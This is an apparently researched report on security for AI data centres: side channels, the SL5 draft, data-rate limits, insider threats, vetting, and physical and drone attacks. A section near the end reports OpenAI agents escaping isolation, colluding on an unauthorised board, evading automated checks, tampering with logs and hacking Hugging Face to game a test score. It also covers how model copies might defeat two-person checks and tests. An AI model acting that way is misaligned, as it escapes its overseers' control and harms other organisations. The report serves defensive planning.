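For decades, spies have used side channels, the unintended signals that computers give off. In one case from RAND's report, the CIA studied the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine, then listened to it with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. In another, researchers used equipment that cost about $3,000 to recover decryption keys from outside the room.

Malware can also produce a signal deliberately. *SmartAttack* (2025) reviews laboratory demonstrations in which researchers sent data out of isolated computers by radio, light, magnetism, vibration and temperature. There is less evidence of these methods being used outside the laboratory than of ordinary eavesdropping. WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's research blog, noted that no publicly disclosed attack had used any of the theoretical techniques. That was five years ago, and attacks that used them may have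 stayed secret.

Side channels are slow, so many experts think stealing a whole model through one is infeasible. But an encryption key is only a few hundred bits long, and it may be all a thief needs if they already have an encrypted copy of the weights. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Independent researchers find this hard to check because chip makers keep their designs private.

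### Cooling, power and training data

A site can isolate the computers that hold its weights from the internet but leave its chillers online. Pumps, fans, generators and batteries all have computerised controls, and their manufacturers often want to monitor them remotely. In RAND's account of the breach at the American retailer Target, attackers first entered the network of a heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to reach customer data.

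If an attacker stops the cooling, the processors will usually shut themselves down before they burn. The site would lose the time until it restarts and any work since the last saved copy, including any memories an emulated person had formed since then. Software can also damage machinery, which would take longer to repair. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its controls.

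An attacker could get past an air gap by tampering with training data, because the site's own staff bring that data in. Developers import enormous quantities of it, and a small amount of tampered data could teach a model a hidden behaviour or spoil its research. The tampering may never set off an alarm. An emulation has a similar weakness, since it learns from whatever its keepers let it read and see.

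### The SL5 draft standard

IAPS complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Two drafts from 2026 begin to fill this gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, analyses threats and gives basic recommendations. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets much stricter rules.

| Rule in the SL5 draft | What it should stop | Cost in use |
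|---|---|---|
| No outside connections to the main network | Remote break-ins, and malware that reports home over the internet | Staff lose online tools, and outside data must wait in a separate area for screening |
| Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for machines that handle the weights | An intruder who moves from an ordinary research computer to the weights | Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly |
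| Only approved, digitally signed code in the enclaves | Malware and unauthorised changes | Researchers can't write or try out code there, and must have it tested and signed first |
| Shielded rooms and racks, with filtered power | Radio and power-line leaks | Hardly any windows, and no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls |
| A hardware limit on data leaving each enclave | Bulk copying of weights | Large files must stay inside or leave on encrypted disks |

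Automated research, in which AI models write and run their own experiments, would take place outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues allow this so that researchers can experiment quickly with code that hasn't passed full human review. The experiments would run on confined machines with few privileges, so a bad program should do less harm.

The draft depends partly on chips that manufacturers don't yet sell. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI processor that can keep its memory secret even from the computer it is plugged into. Nvidia's Blackwell processors still rely on that computer's main chip for some of this protection, and commercial makers don't claim to protect against physical attack. Approving code piece by piece also leaves a loophole, because an attacker may be able to combine several harmless operations into one that leaks data. Signed code can't be trusted if the people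 or machines holding the keys are compromised, as Stuxnet's stolen signatures showed.

Thiergart and colleagues require the best available screening for poisoned data, along with research into better methods, but admit that this screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They also leave open how to separate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several secure areas share. Their draft therefore gives much firmer guidance on preventing theft than on preventing tampering or shutdown.

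### The limit on outgoing data

The effect of the last rule in the table is simple to calculate. Suppose that a model's weights fill 5 terabytes, which is 2.5 trillion weights at two bytes each. At eight bits to a byte, the file contains 4 × 10¹³ bits. Copying it out through a connection of 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. If the hardware allows only 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) a second, it takes 40 million seconds, or about 463 days.

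The table extends this to other secrets. Its last column assumes a side channel that carries 100 bits a second.

| What leaves | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | Instantly | Instantly | 3 seconds |
| A 5,000-word description of a training method | Instantly | A quarter of a second | 40 minutes |
| The model, compressed to a quarter of its size | 3 hours | 116 days | 3,200 years |
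| The model, 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 463 days | 12,700 years |
| The smallest human emulation, 8,000 terabytes | 2 years | 2,000 years | 20 million years |

The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, provided it is built into the hardware and an intruder can't raise it with a command. After 463 days the stolen model would probably be out of date. But a thief who can tolerate some loss of quality from compression might accept 116 days, so planners should base the limit on the smallest useful copy.

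RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. How much a limit hinders work depends largely on what the site does. One megabit a second is about 20,000 English words a second, so a few hundred scientists asking questions would never notice that limit. But if 10,000 AI agents ran in the enclave and each sent out 100 words a second, they would need about 48 megabits a second, which is enough to send out the whole model in ten days.

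Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. Reducing traffic is harder for developers who want to train one model across several distant facilities, because the facilities must constantly exchange very large updates. The facilities might have to send disks once a day instead, and it isn't clear that training would work that way. The draft leaves each site to choose a number for the limit that suits its model and its enemies.

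### Short secrets

A limit on bulk data does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, the second row of the table, because they are so short. They are also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. If that rate held, someone who stole two years of improvements could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

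A visitor could photograph a secret on a screen, and an employee could remember it and repeat it outside work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, in which each person learns only what their work requires. This slows research, because people can't easily build on work they aren't allowed to see.

An emulation of someone who knows secrets contains both kinds of data. Copying out the emulation itself would take centuries under the limit, but the emulated person could reveal a name or a password in one line of text.

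A model's answers are also a kind of leak, because a rival with enough of them can train an imitation without obtaining the weights. This technique is called distillation. At one megabit per second, about 1.8 billion words can leave the site in a day, so the site has to control who receives the answers as well as how fast they leave.

A site's owner may at least be able to check later what data went out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable that enters or leaves a cluster and recording a digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could then demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint. A gateway would remove messages hidden in the traffic's timing or address labels. They designed the method for checking compliance with international AI agreements, but a site's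 owner could use it too. It covers only the cables, so it would miss anything an employee said outside the site.

### RAND's design for running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more restricted site, used for inference (running a finished model) but not for training. The design divides the site into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes. A data diode lets information travel in only one direction, typically because one end of an optical fibre has a transmitter but no receiver. An intruder therefore can't send commands back through a cable that carries answers out.

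Most computer communication needs to go both ways. A web browser, for example, requests each piece of a page and confirms that it arrived. Across a diode the sender gets no confirmation, so engineers need special software to cope with lost data. The diode also controls only the direction of the data, so a malicious file can still enter through the inward link and a stolen secret can leave through the outward one.

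RAND adds formal verification for the most important components, which means proving mathematically that a component's design meets its specification for every possible input. This gives much stronger assurance than ordinary testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. But the proof covers only the design and the properties the engineers specified. The specification may omit heat or radio leaks, or a factory may build a chip that differs from the design.

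Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, so the design keeps features to a minimum and does not let the software change. It also limits connections and physical access. RAND accepts that few customers could work this way, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that trains a new model every few months would need a different design for training.

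In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, but it now believes an SL5 inference centre can be built with proven technology. The change is smaller than it seems, because the new design gives up much of what an ordinary data centre does. RAND also asks for detailed designs and prototypes before wider use, so its claim rests more on proven components than on a complete centre that has survived a serious attack.

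### Attackers with AI

AI has made it much easier to find the software flaws that an attack needs. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory discusses the announcement and argues that attackers may soon find openings faster than defenders can close them. The count is Anthropic's claim about its own product, but Stuxnet needed only about four such flaws, and RAND reported in 2024 that single zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million.

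Newly published flaws are a particular worry for air-gapped sites, which are slow to install patches. Ordinary companies may fix a flaw the day it becomes public, but an isolated site must first inspect the patch and carry it in. A site with fixed software may never install it. This strengthens the case for RAND's approach of using very little software and proving the critical parts correct. Defenders can also use AI to search their own code for flaws before installing it, which is easier when there is less code.

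Bahrami and colleagues think AI will remove the limits that kept past cyber-attacks from deciding wars. Human teams could prepare only so many targets, write only so many attacks and run only so many operations at once. When Russia attacked Ukrainian communications and energy systems in 2022, the Ukrainians recovered quickly. Bahrami and colleagues compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery, and predict that AI will let attackers strike again before the victim has finished repairing the previous damage. A series of temporary outages could then be as bad as permanent destruction. (Two of the five authors work at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI hacking agents, so they may be inclined to expect a lot from them.)

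AI's ability to write new malware in minutes is a greater threat to a power grid on the internet than to an isolated site, where somebody still has to get each new version across the air gap. The gap may not keep a determined attacker out, but it slows the attacker down, which gives engineers time to recover. This benefit disappears if the attacker's software can make its own decisions after it arrives. Stuxnet followed a plan people had written beforehand, but malware with a capable AI model inside it, or with access to one already running at the site, could study the machines it found and adapt.

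AI also complicates RAND's grading of attackers by staff and budget. A hundred people with good AI tools might soon do work that once took a thousand, which would move a standard state operation (OC4) toward the top grade (OC5). The operation would still lack some of what makes OC5 attackers so dangerous, such as agents and listening posts that a state has spent decades putting in place.

### Could anything stop OC5?

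The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their disagreement was partly about how often an attacker defeats each layer of defence and partly about whether the layers are independent.

RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a very strong attacker has an 80% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 64% (0.8²) at SL3, 41% (0.8⁴) at SL4 and 17% (0.8⁸) at SL5. Even quite poor layers therefore add up to a real obstacle, as long as a failure in one doesn't make failures in the others more likely.

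If four of the eight layers use chips from the same manufacturer, and tampering with those chips defeats all four, the site effectively has five layers and the attacker's chance rises to 0.8⁵, or 33%. A bribed administrator who looks after several layers would have a similar effect. Thiergart and colleagues try to prevent dependence on a single supplier on long-distance links by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. Doing the same for AI processors would be much harder, because so few companies make them.

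Planners can't determine from the public record which numbers to use. National-security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of, so published cases make strong attackers look less successful than they are. Most attacks that strong defences stopped are also secret, which biases the record in the other direction. RAND's cautious definition of SL5 therefore seems about right.

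A planner should probably assume that an OC5 attacker will eventually get some software into the site, and so spend part of the budget on limiting what that software could do there.

### Machinery that software can't wreck

Steffenson argues for this approach in power grids, water systems and hospitals. Engineers at his laboratory first identify the functions that must not fail and work out how the equipment performs them. They then redesign the equipment so that no digital command can cause the worst failures. Some equipment can stay connected, and operators can keep their screens and remote controls, as long as anyone who misuses them can do only limited damage.

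At an AI site, safeguards that work without computers are mostly fairly old technology. A spring-loaded valve opens when the pressure in a cooling pipe gets too high, whatever the control computer reports. A mechanical governor can cut off a generator's fuel if it spins too fast. A temperature switch wired directly to a rack's power supply will turn off an overheating rack even if malware is showing the operators normal readings, as Stuxnet did. Hand-operated pumps and valves would let staff restart the cooling before removing the malware from the computers.

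These devices don't prevent an outage, and an attacker might cause one by triggering them repeatedly. Such an outage would last hours or days, whereas a ruined generator or chiller could take months to replace. Simple machinery is also less efficient, and someone has to inspect it and practise using it. Steffenson believes redesign is becoming competitive with ever-growing spending on digital defence, but he gives no figures, and his laboratory has promoted the method for years. Redesign is easier to justify for a new site, because the engineers can include these devices before construction begins.

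The hardware limit on outgoing data uses the same idea against theft. Tampering is harder to contain this way because no valve can detect that a document is poisoned. Digital fingerprints can expose changes to approved data and code, as they can with finished weights, but they wouldn't help if the data was already poisoned when staff approved it.

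## What could staff, or the AI itself, do from inside?

Every defence against outsiders has to make an exception for staff, because somebody must approve the training data, sign the code, hold the encryption keys and repair the chillers. Staff who want to do harm already have access, so they don't have to climb the fence or cross the air gap. They also know which cameras work and what their colleagues would consider normal.

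In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan report that insiders commit a large share of thefts even from heavily guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody noticed the material being taken, and Bunn and Sagan think insiders were responsible for those too. This is partly a selection effect, since strong guards stop most burglars and the thieves who succeed are mostly people the guards have let in. But a secret AI site would also have strong guards, so planners should expect the same pattern there.

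### How insiders arise

Some insiders attack because of their beliefs. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist with extreme religious and political views, killed 13 people at the Fort Hood base in Texas. At an AI site, an engineer who became convinced that the project would kill everyone might sabotage it.

Other insiders want money. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. A buyer may also pose as someone the insider would like to help, so the insider doesn't know who he is working for.

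Criminals or states can also coerce a loyal employee. In the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, a gang held the families of two bank officials hostage and forced the officials to help steal more than £26 million.

A state can also get an agent hired without the employer suspecting anything. In 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that a newly hired software engineer was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check.

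Some insiders mean no harm, such as the contractor who may have carried Stuxnet into Natanz or the Anthropic employee whom a stranger followed through the door.

### The turbine at Doel

Doel 4 is a 1,039-megawatt nuclear reactor in northern Belgium. On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine, in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The valve lets staff empty the oil into a reserve tank during a fire, but there was no fire and nobody had given the order. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The plant shut down automatically, but the loss of oil badly damaged the turbine.

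Some 600 people worked on the repair, and the reactor restarted on 19 December, according to *Doel 4*, by the operator, Electrabel. It had been off for 136 days, in which it could have generated up to 3.4 terawatt-hours. The early estimate for repairs was €30 million, but the later figure, in The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*, is more than €100 million.

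Investigators concluded that the sabotage was the work of an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. They also found locks filled with glue and pumps that somebody had shut down. But no camera covered the valve, and the badge system was poor. One witness described an unknown white man in dark clothing and glasses or goggles. Prosecutors told AFP (2016) that they had not ruled out terrorism or an "act of vengeance". The inquiry closed after seven years without charges, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. The plant began requiring at least two people to enter its strategic areas together only after the sabotage.

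The valve had to be easy to open, because a lock could delay someone fighting a fire. An AI site would have many such devices, including emergency power switches and the hand-operated cooling valves that let staff recover from malware. Machinery that no hacker can reach may be quite easy for a technician to sabotage. Cameras and a second person protect these devices better than locks, because they don't slow down staff responding to a real emergency.

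### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential details of the chips, networks and software in its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports prosecutors' allegations that he copied files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes him pitching Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November 2023, hoping to become a successful entrepreneur. Prosecutors also said that an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at work while he was promoting the company in China.

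Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a former Google engineer took more than 500 files. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that he took about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which here meant stealing the secrets to benefit China's government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, more than the six-month maximum suggested by the sentencing guidelines.

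Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

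At sentencing Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", but Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his August ruling as describing it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The second description is more worrying for planners, because a disorganised thief still copied files for nearly a year. The defence argued that many of the documents were open to many of Google's employees and contractors. This failed as a defence, but if it is true, Google could have reduced the loss by giving fewer people access.

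### Fewer people, and never one alone

Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a harmful insider in any year, independently of the others. (Nobody knows the real rate.) If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one becomes a harmful insider in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 5% if 50 people do.

A two-person rule reduces the risk further because an attack then needs two insiders. Among 50 people there are 1,225 possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of containing two insiders, so the chance that the site has such a pair is about 0.1%. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people present at all times in any room with access to protected information, and two people to approve critical operations on the weights. Ideally the machines would enforce this by splitting a secret key, so that neither person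 could act alone.

The calculation fails if the two people aren't independent. The Belfast gang coerced two officials by threatening both their families, and friends or members of the same political group might act together willingly. Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that insiders won't conspire. The second person may also be tired, or unable to follow what the first is doing. Checking a thousand lines of code before approving them takes much more skill than watching someone open a valve. After a year without incident, people also tend to sign without looking.

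The two-person rule also requires more staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people in one room around the clock takes at least nine employees working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. At a site with several such rooms, the rule could lengthen the list of people with access.

### Vetting

Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five sensitivity levels (SenL), from ordinary office access to custody of the weights.

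| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Much the same | The same |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
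| SenL-5 | Interviews, with rescreening every 13 months; intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians; limits on later employment |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected rooms without an escort. Even someone at SenL-4 needs one.

The SenL-3 rules would have required Ding to report his Chinese contacts and accept limits on a second job. But those rules depended on his honesty, and he hid both companies. They would have given Google grounds to dismiss him but would not have revealed what he was doing. His copying lasted less than twelve months, so even at SenL-5 it could have started and finished between two screenings. Monitoring had a better chance of catching him. A badge used at the office while its owner is speaking at an event in Beijing is a fairly clear warning if someone compares the badge records with the owner's whereabouts.

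The disclosure form is modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company has no access to intelligence files and may consult only sources lawfully open to it. American law also bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors, asking about disabilities before making a job offer, or rejecting people because of their national origin. Employers generally can't prefer citizens to permanent residents either, unless a law or government contract requires it. Thiergart and colleagues think sites may need government help, which could come through classified contracts or new legal powers.

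Government vetting also delays work. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, argued that American clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that strict compartments would make research prohibitively unproductive. A race with a rival state makes this problem harder to resolve, because losing six months to vetting sets a site back in the way a saboteur would want.

### Monitoring and unfair suspicion

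Insider crimes often follow visible disgruntlement or conflict with coworkers, according to NIST guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues. They want security, personnel and legal staff to tell each other about such signs and suspend access when the risk rises. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review of about 35 years of research, likewise argues for attention to human factors, not just technical measures.

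The signs help only if someone acts on them. Before the Fort Hood shooting, colleagues had heard Hasan's extreme views and the FBI knew he had emailed a militant preacher, yet he kept his post. People hesitate partly because most people with grievances are harmless. Suppose a site has 2,000 staff, two of them dangerous, and its monitoring flags 90% of dangerous people and 1% of the rest. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous people and about 20 harmless ones, so about 11 of every 12 people flagged will be harmless. Investigators who treat them as guilty could give them a grievance they didn't have before.

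A ban on Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out of Google, but it would also have excluded many engineers who stole nothing, and it wouldn't stop a US citizen from taking a bribe. The US Justice Department ran a China Initiative against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, and ended it after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused the program of bias. Thiergart thinks that AI companies can't replace their foreign technical staff, and that the United States should welcome anyone who wants to be on its side and can pass newly designed checks. Those checks would look at conduct and undisclosed ties, which were also the best warning signs in Ding's case.

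### When the AI is the insider

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased OpenAI research model was the main driver. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents also obtained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud.

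At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The agents were trying to make a test's scoring system accept cheating, partly by trying to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

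According to this account, the agents were trying to raise their score, and the investigators didn't find a plan to seize power. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards and asked them to hack things, so crossing a boundary was a smaller step for them than it would be for an office assistant. But neither point helps someone planning a secure site much, because the second company's systems were just as compromised as they would have been if the motive had been more serious.

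OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in May, more than two months before the breach, and the company has acknowledged that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach. The outside investigators can say less about those earlier weeks because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the text that beSpacific (2026) reposted, the three investigators say they had six days in total on the company's premises.

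The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents evaded automated checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. This may mean that human supervisors would have caught them, or only that few humans were watching closely enough to be worth avoiding. The article also notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer puts a model on the market. That duty would never apply to a government that kept its model on a secret site.

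Some security measures for staff work better on an AI. Its keepers can record everything it reads and writes, test it thousands of times, and give it access to one file for one minute. The two-person rule works much worse if one copy of a model checks another, since copies have the same training and may share the same unwanted goal. The site may then in effect have one insider approving its own request. A different model, or a person who understands the work, would be a more independent check. Vetting is also uncertain, because a model might recognise a test and behave better during it.

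The first SL5 draft, which has no measures specific to misaligned AI, appeared four months before the incident. Some of its defences against states would also work against an AI. The limit on outgoing data applies to any sender, and the shielded racks would block an AI from signalling through its own radio emissions. But a future draft should specify how many agents may run together, whether they may exchange messages, and who can stop them all at once. Thiergart believes that no system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and that strong containment would only give people time to find something better. Nobody can test that claim yet, but it is a good reason not to treat containment as a substitute for alignment.

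### An emulation as an insider

An emulation of a trusted scientist would remember passing her background check and might begin with all her loyalties. Its keepers would know far more about its character than about a new AI model's. But its circumstances would be very different from hers. It might learn that it can't go home, that another version of itself is living with its family, and that its employer can pause or edit it.

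Those serious grievances could grow quickly. If the emulation ran ten times faster than a brain, it would live through nearly eleven years between screenings 13 months apart. Two copies made on the same day would share the same complaints, so they could hardly serve as the two people in a two-person rule. An emulation could also appeal to a guard's sympathy, and the guard might reasonably decide that helping it was right.

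If an emulation has a grievance, its keepers could restore it to a state from before the grievance arose, or remove the memory that caused it. This would be effective security, but it might also be a grave wrong if the emulation is a person. They could instead address the grievance itself. Bunn and Sagan think that many insider attacks at nuclear plants, including one in which someone detonated explosives on a reactor vessel, were meant to send management a message. Staff who can get a fair hearing have less reason to send a message that way. An emulation would need at least a fair hearing, along with someone outside the security team who could hear its complaint and had the authority to change its conditions.

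## Could guards, walls and air defence stop an armed attack?

Unlike insiders, an armed group from outside has to get through the fence. The standard way to plan against such a group is to compare the time the attackers need with the time the guards need to respond. Mary Lynn Garcia set out the method in a textbook she wrote at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops security for American nuclear sites. Sensors and people detect the intruders, barriers delay them, and guards respond.

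Barriers alone can only delay attackers. A fit person can climb a fence in seconds, and someone with the right tools will eventually get through a concrete wall. The delay gives guards time to arrive, but only if the alarm goes off before the attackers get past the barrier.

Suppose intruders need 12 minutes to get through the fence, cross the yard, break through the walls and reach the machines. The guards need 10 minutes to confirm the alarm, collect their weapons and get into position. If a sensor on the fence detects the intruders, the guards arrive with 2 minutes to spare. If the first alarm comes at the inner wall, the intruders need only 6 more minutes, and the guards arrive 4 minutes too late.

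The site could fix this by strengthening the inner wall until it takes more than 10 minutes to break through, or by stationing guards 5 minutes away. A second fence without sensors wouldn't help, because the intruders would be past it before anybody noticed them. Garcia uses the term "critical detection point" for the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. Planners have to find this point for every route in, since attackers who have studied the site will choose the worst-protected route.

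The deadline also depends on what the intruders want. Saboteurs with explosives need only reach the machines, but thieves have to collect the data and get out. Copying a large model might take about half an hour, so guards who need 10 minutes to arrive could catch the thieves even after a late alarm. Thieves who pulled out the drives instead would be much quicker.

### Multiplying the chances

Detecting intruders in time isn't enough, because the alarm must also reach the guards and the guards must win the fight. Suppose the chance of timely detection is 0.9, the chance that the alarm gets through is 0.95, and the chance that the guards then win is 0.8:

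0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684

Nearly a third of such attacks would therefore succeed, although no part of the defence looks especially bad on its own. Perfect sensors and alarms would raise the chance of stopping an attack only to 0.8. With the original sensors and alarms, raising the guards' chance of winning to 0.95 would give 0.81.

These numbers aren't equally reliable. Engineers can test a fence sensor thousands of times but can only estimate the result of a gunfight from exercises. The 0.8 applies only to a particular number of attackers with particular weapons, usually those in the design basis threat, and a larger force would lower it. Attackers can lower several of the numbers at once, for example by bribing someone in the alarm room.

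### The Virginia plot and the Myanmar coup

A tip-off can give the authorities months to stop an attack before anyone reaches the fence, which a wall cannot do. In January 2021 a member of the public told the FBI about alarming posts on a militia website. The Texan who wrote them planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and hoped to "kill off" about 70% of the internet. In April, three months after the tip, he collected what he thought were explosives from an undercover FBI employee, and agents arrested him. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

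He had also misjudged his target, because Amazon generally arranges its services so that losing one data centre causes little trouble. A site holding the only superintelligence would be much closer to the target he imagined.

Garcia's method assumes that the people with the most guns are on the owner's side, which wasn't true in Myanmar in 2021. Before dawn on 1 February, as the army overthrew the elected government, soldiers with rifles entered telecom companies' data centres, cut cables and ordered technicians to shut down the internet. Company guards couldn't realistically have fought the army, and guards at a government site might have taken orders from the generals.

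A government can also take over a site by law. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin signed a decree in August 2026 that lets the Russian state temporarily run critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. The stated purpose is protection, but a private owner would have no lawful way to keep the officials out.

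The best defence against a seizure is probably to make the site useless to whoever seizes it. Staff could lock the machines with one action, and people in several other places could each hold part of the key needed to restart them. But this would let outsiders disable a national project, which the legitimate government may not accept.

### Drones and missiles

A fence doesn't delay a drone. In the worked example, the barriers' delay would fall from 12 minutes to zero in a drone attack, and the guards would have nobody to fight.

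Only distance delays an attack from the air. If radar detects a low-flying drone 15 kilometres away, a drone travelling at 180 kilometres an hour will arrive in 5 minutes. That is long enough to launch an interceptor if the crew is ready and has permission to fire. A ballistic missile could cover 300 kilometres in about the same time.

The attacker can also send more drones than the defenders can stop. If each of 20 drones has an independent 90% chance of being intercepted, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each has a 99% chance of being intercepted, it is still 18%. These figures probably understate the risk, since a large group of drones can exhaust the supply of interceptors. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates, of which at least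 28 would have got through even if the defenders had stopped 99%.

A private operator may not be allowed to defend itself against drones. Stokel-Walker explains in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian translation of a Scientific American article, that aviation law generally forbids jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission. Jamming also doesn't work on some newer drones, because they don't use radio control signals. A government-linked site has an advantage over a private one if the government has already authorized somebody to fire.

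### The strikes on Amazon in March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to damage a third centre, in Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

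Amazon reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, as well as water damage from firefighting. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but these are designed to keep out intruders, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

Amazon protects its customers mainly by spreading out its equipment. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, separated so that an accident in one shouldn't affect the others. The zones are within 100 kilometres of each other, which is reasonable spacing to protect against a fire but a short flight for a drone. Iranian drone strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates, and the extra traffic strained the third (Halverson, *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*).

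Banking apps and company services failed across the region. Hindustan Times reported that more than six months later, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each place.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had restarted their work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure, but it doesn't expect to have more news on Bahrain until early 2027, according to *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* (BolNews).

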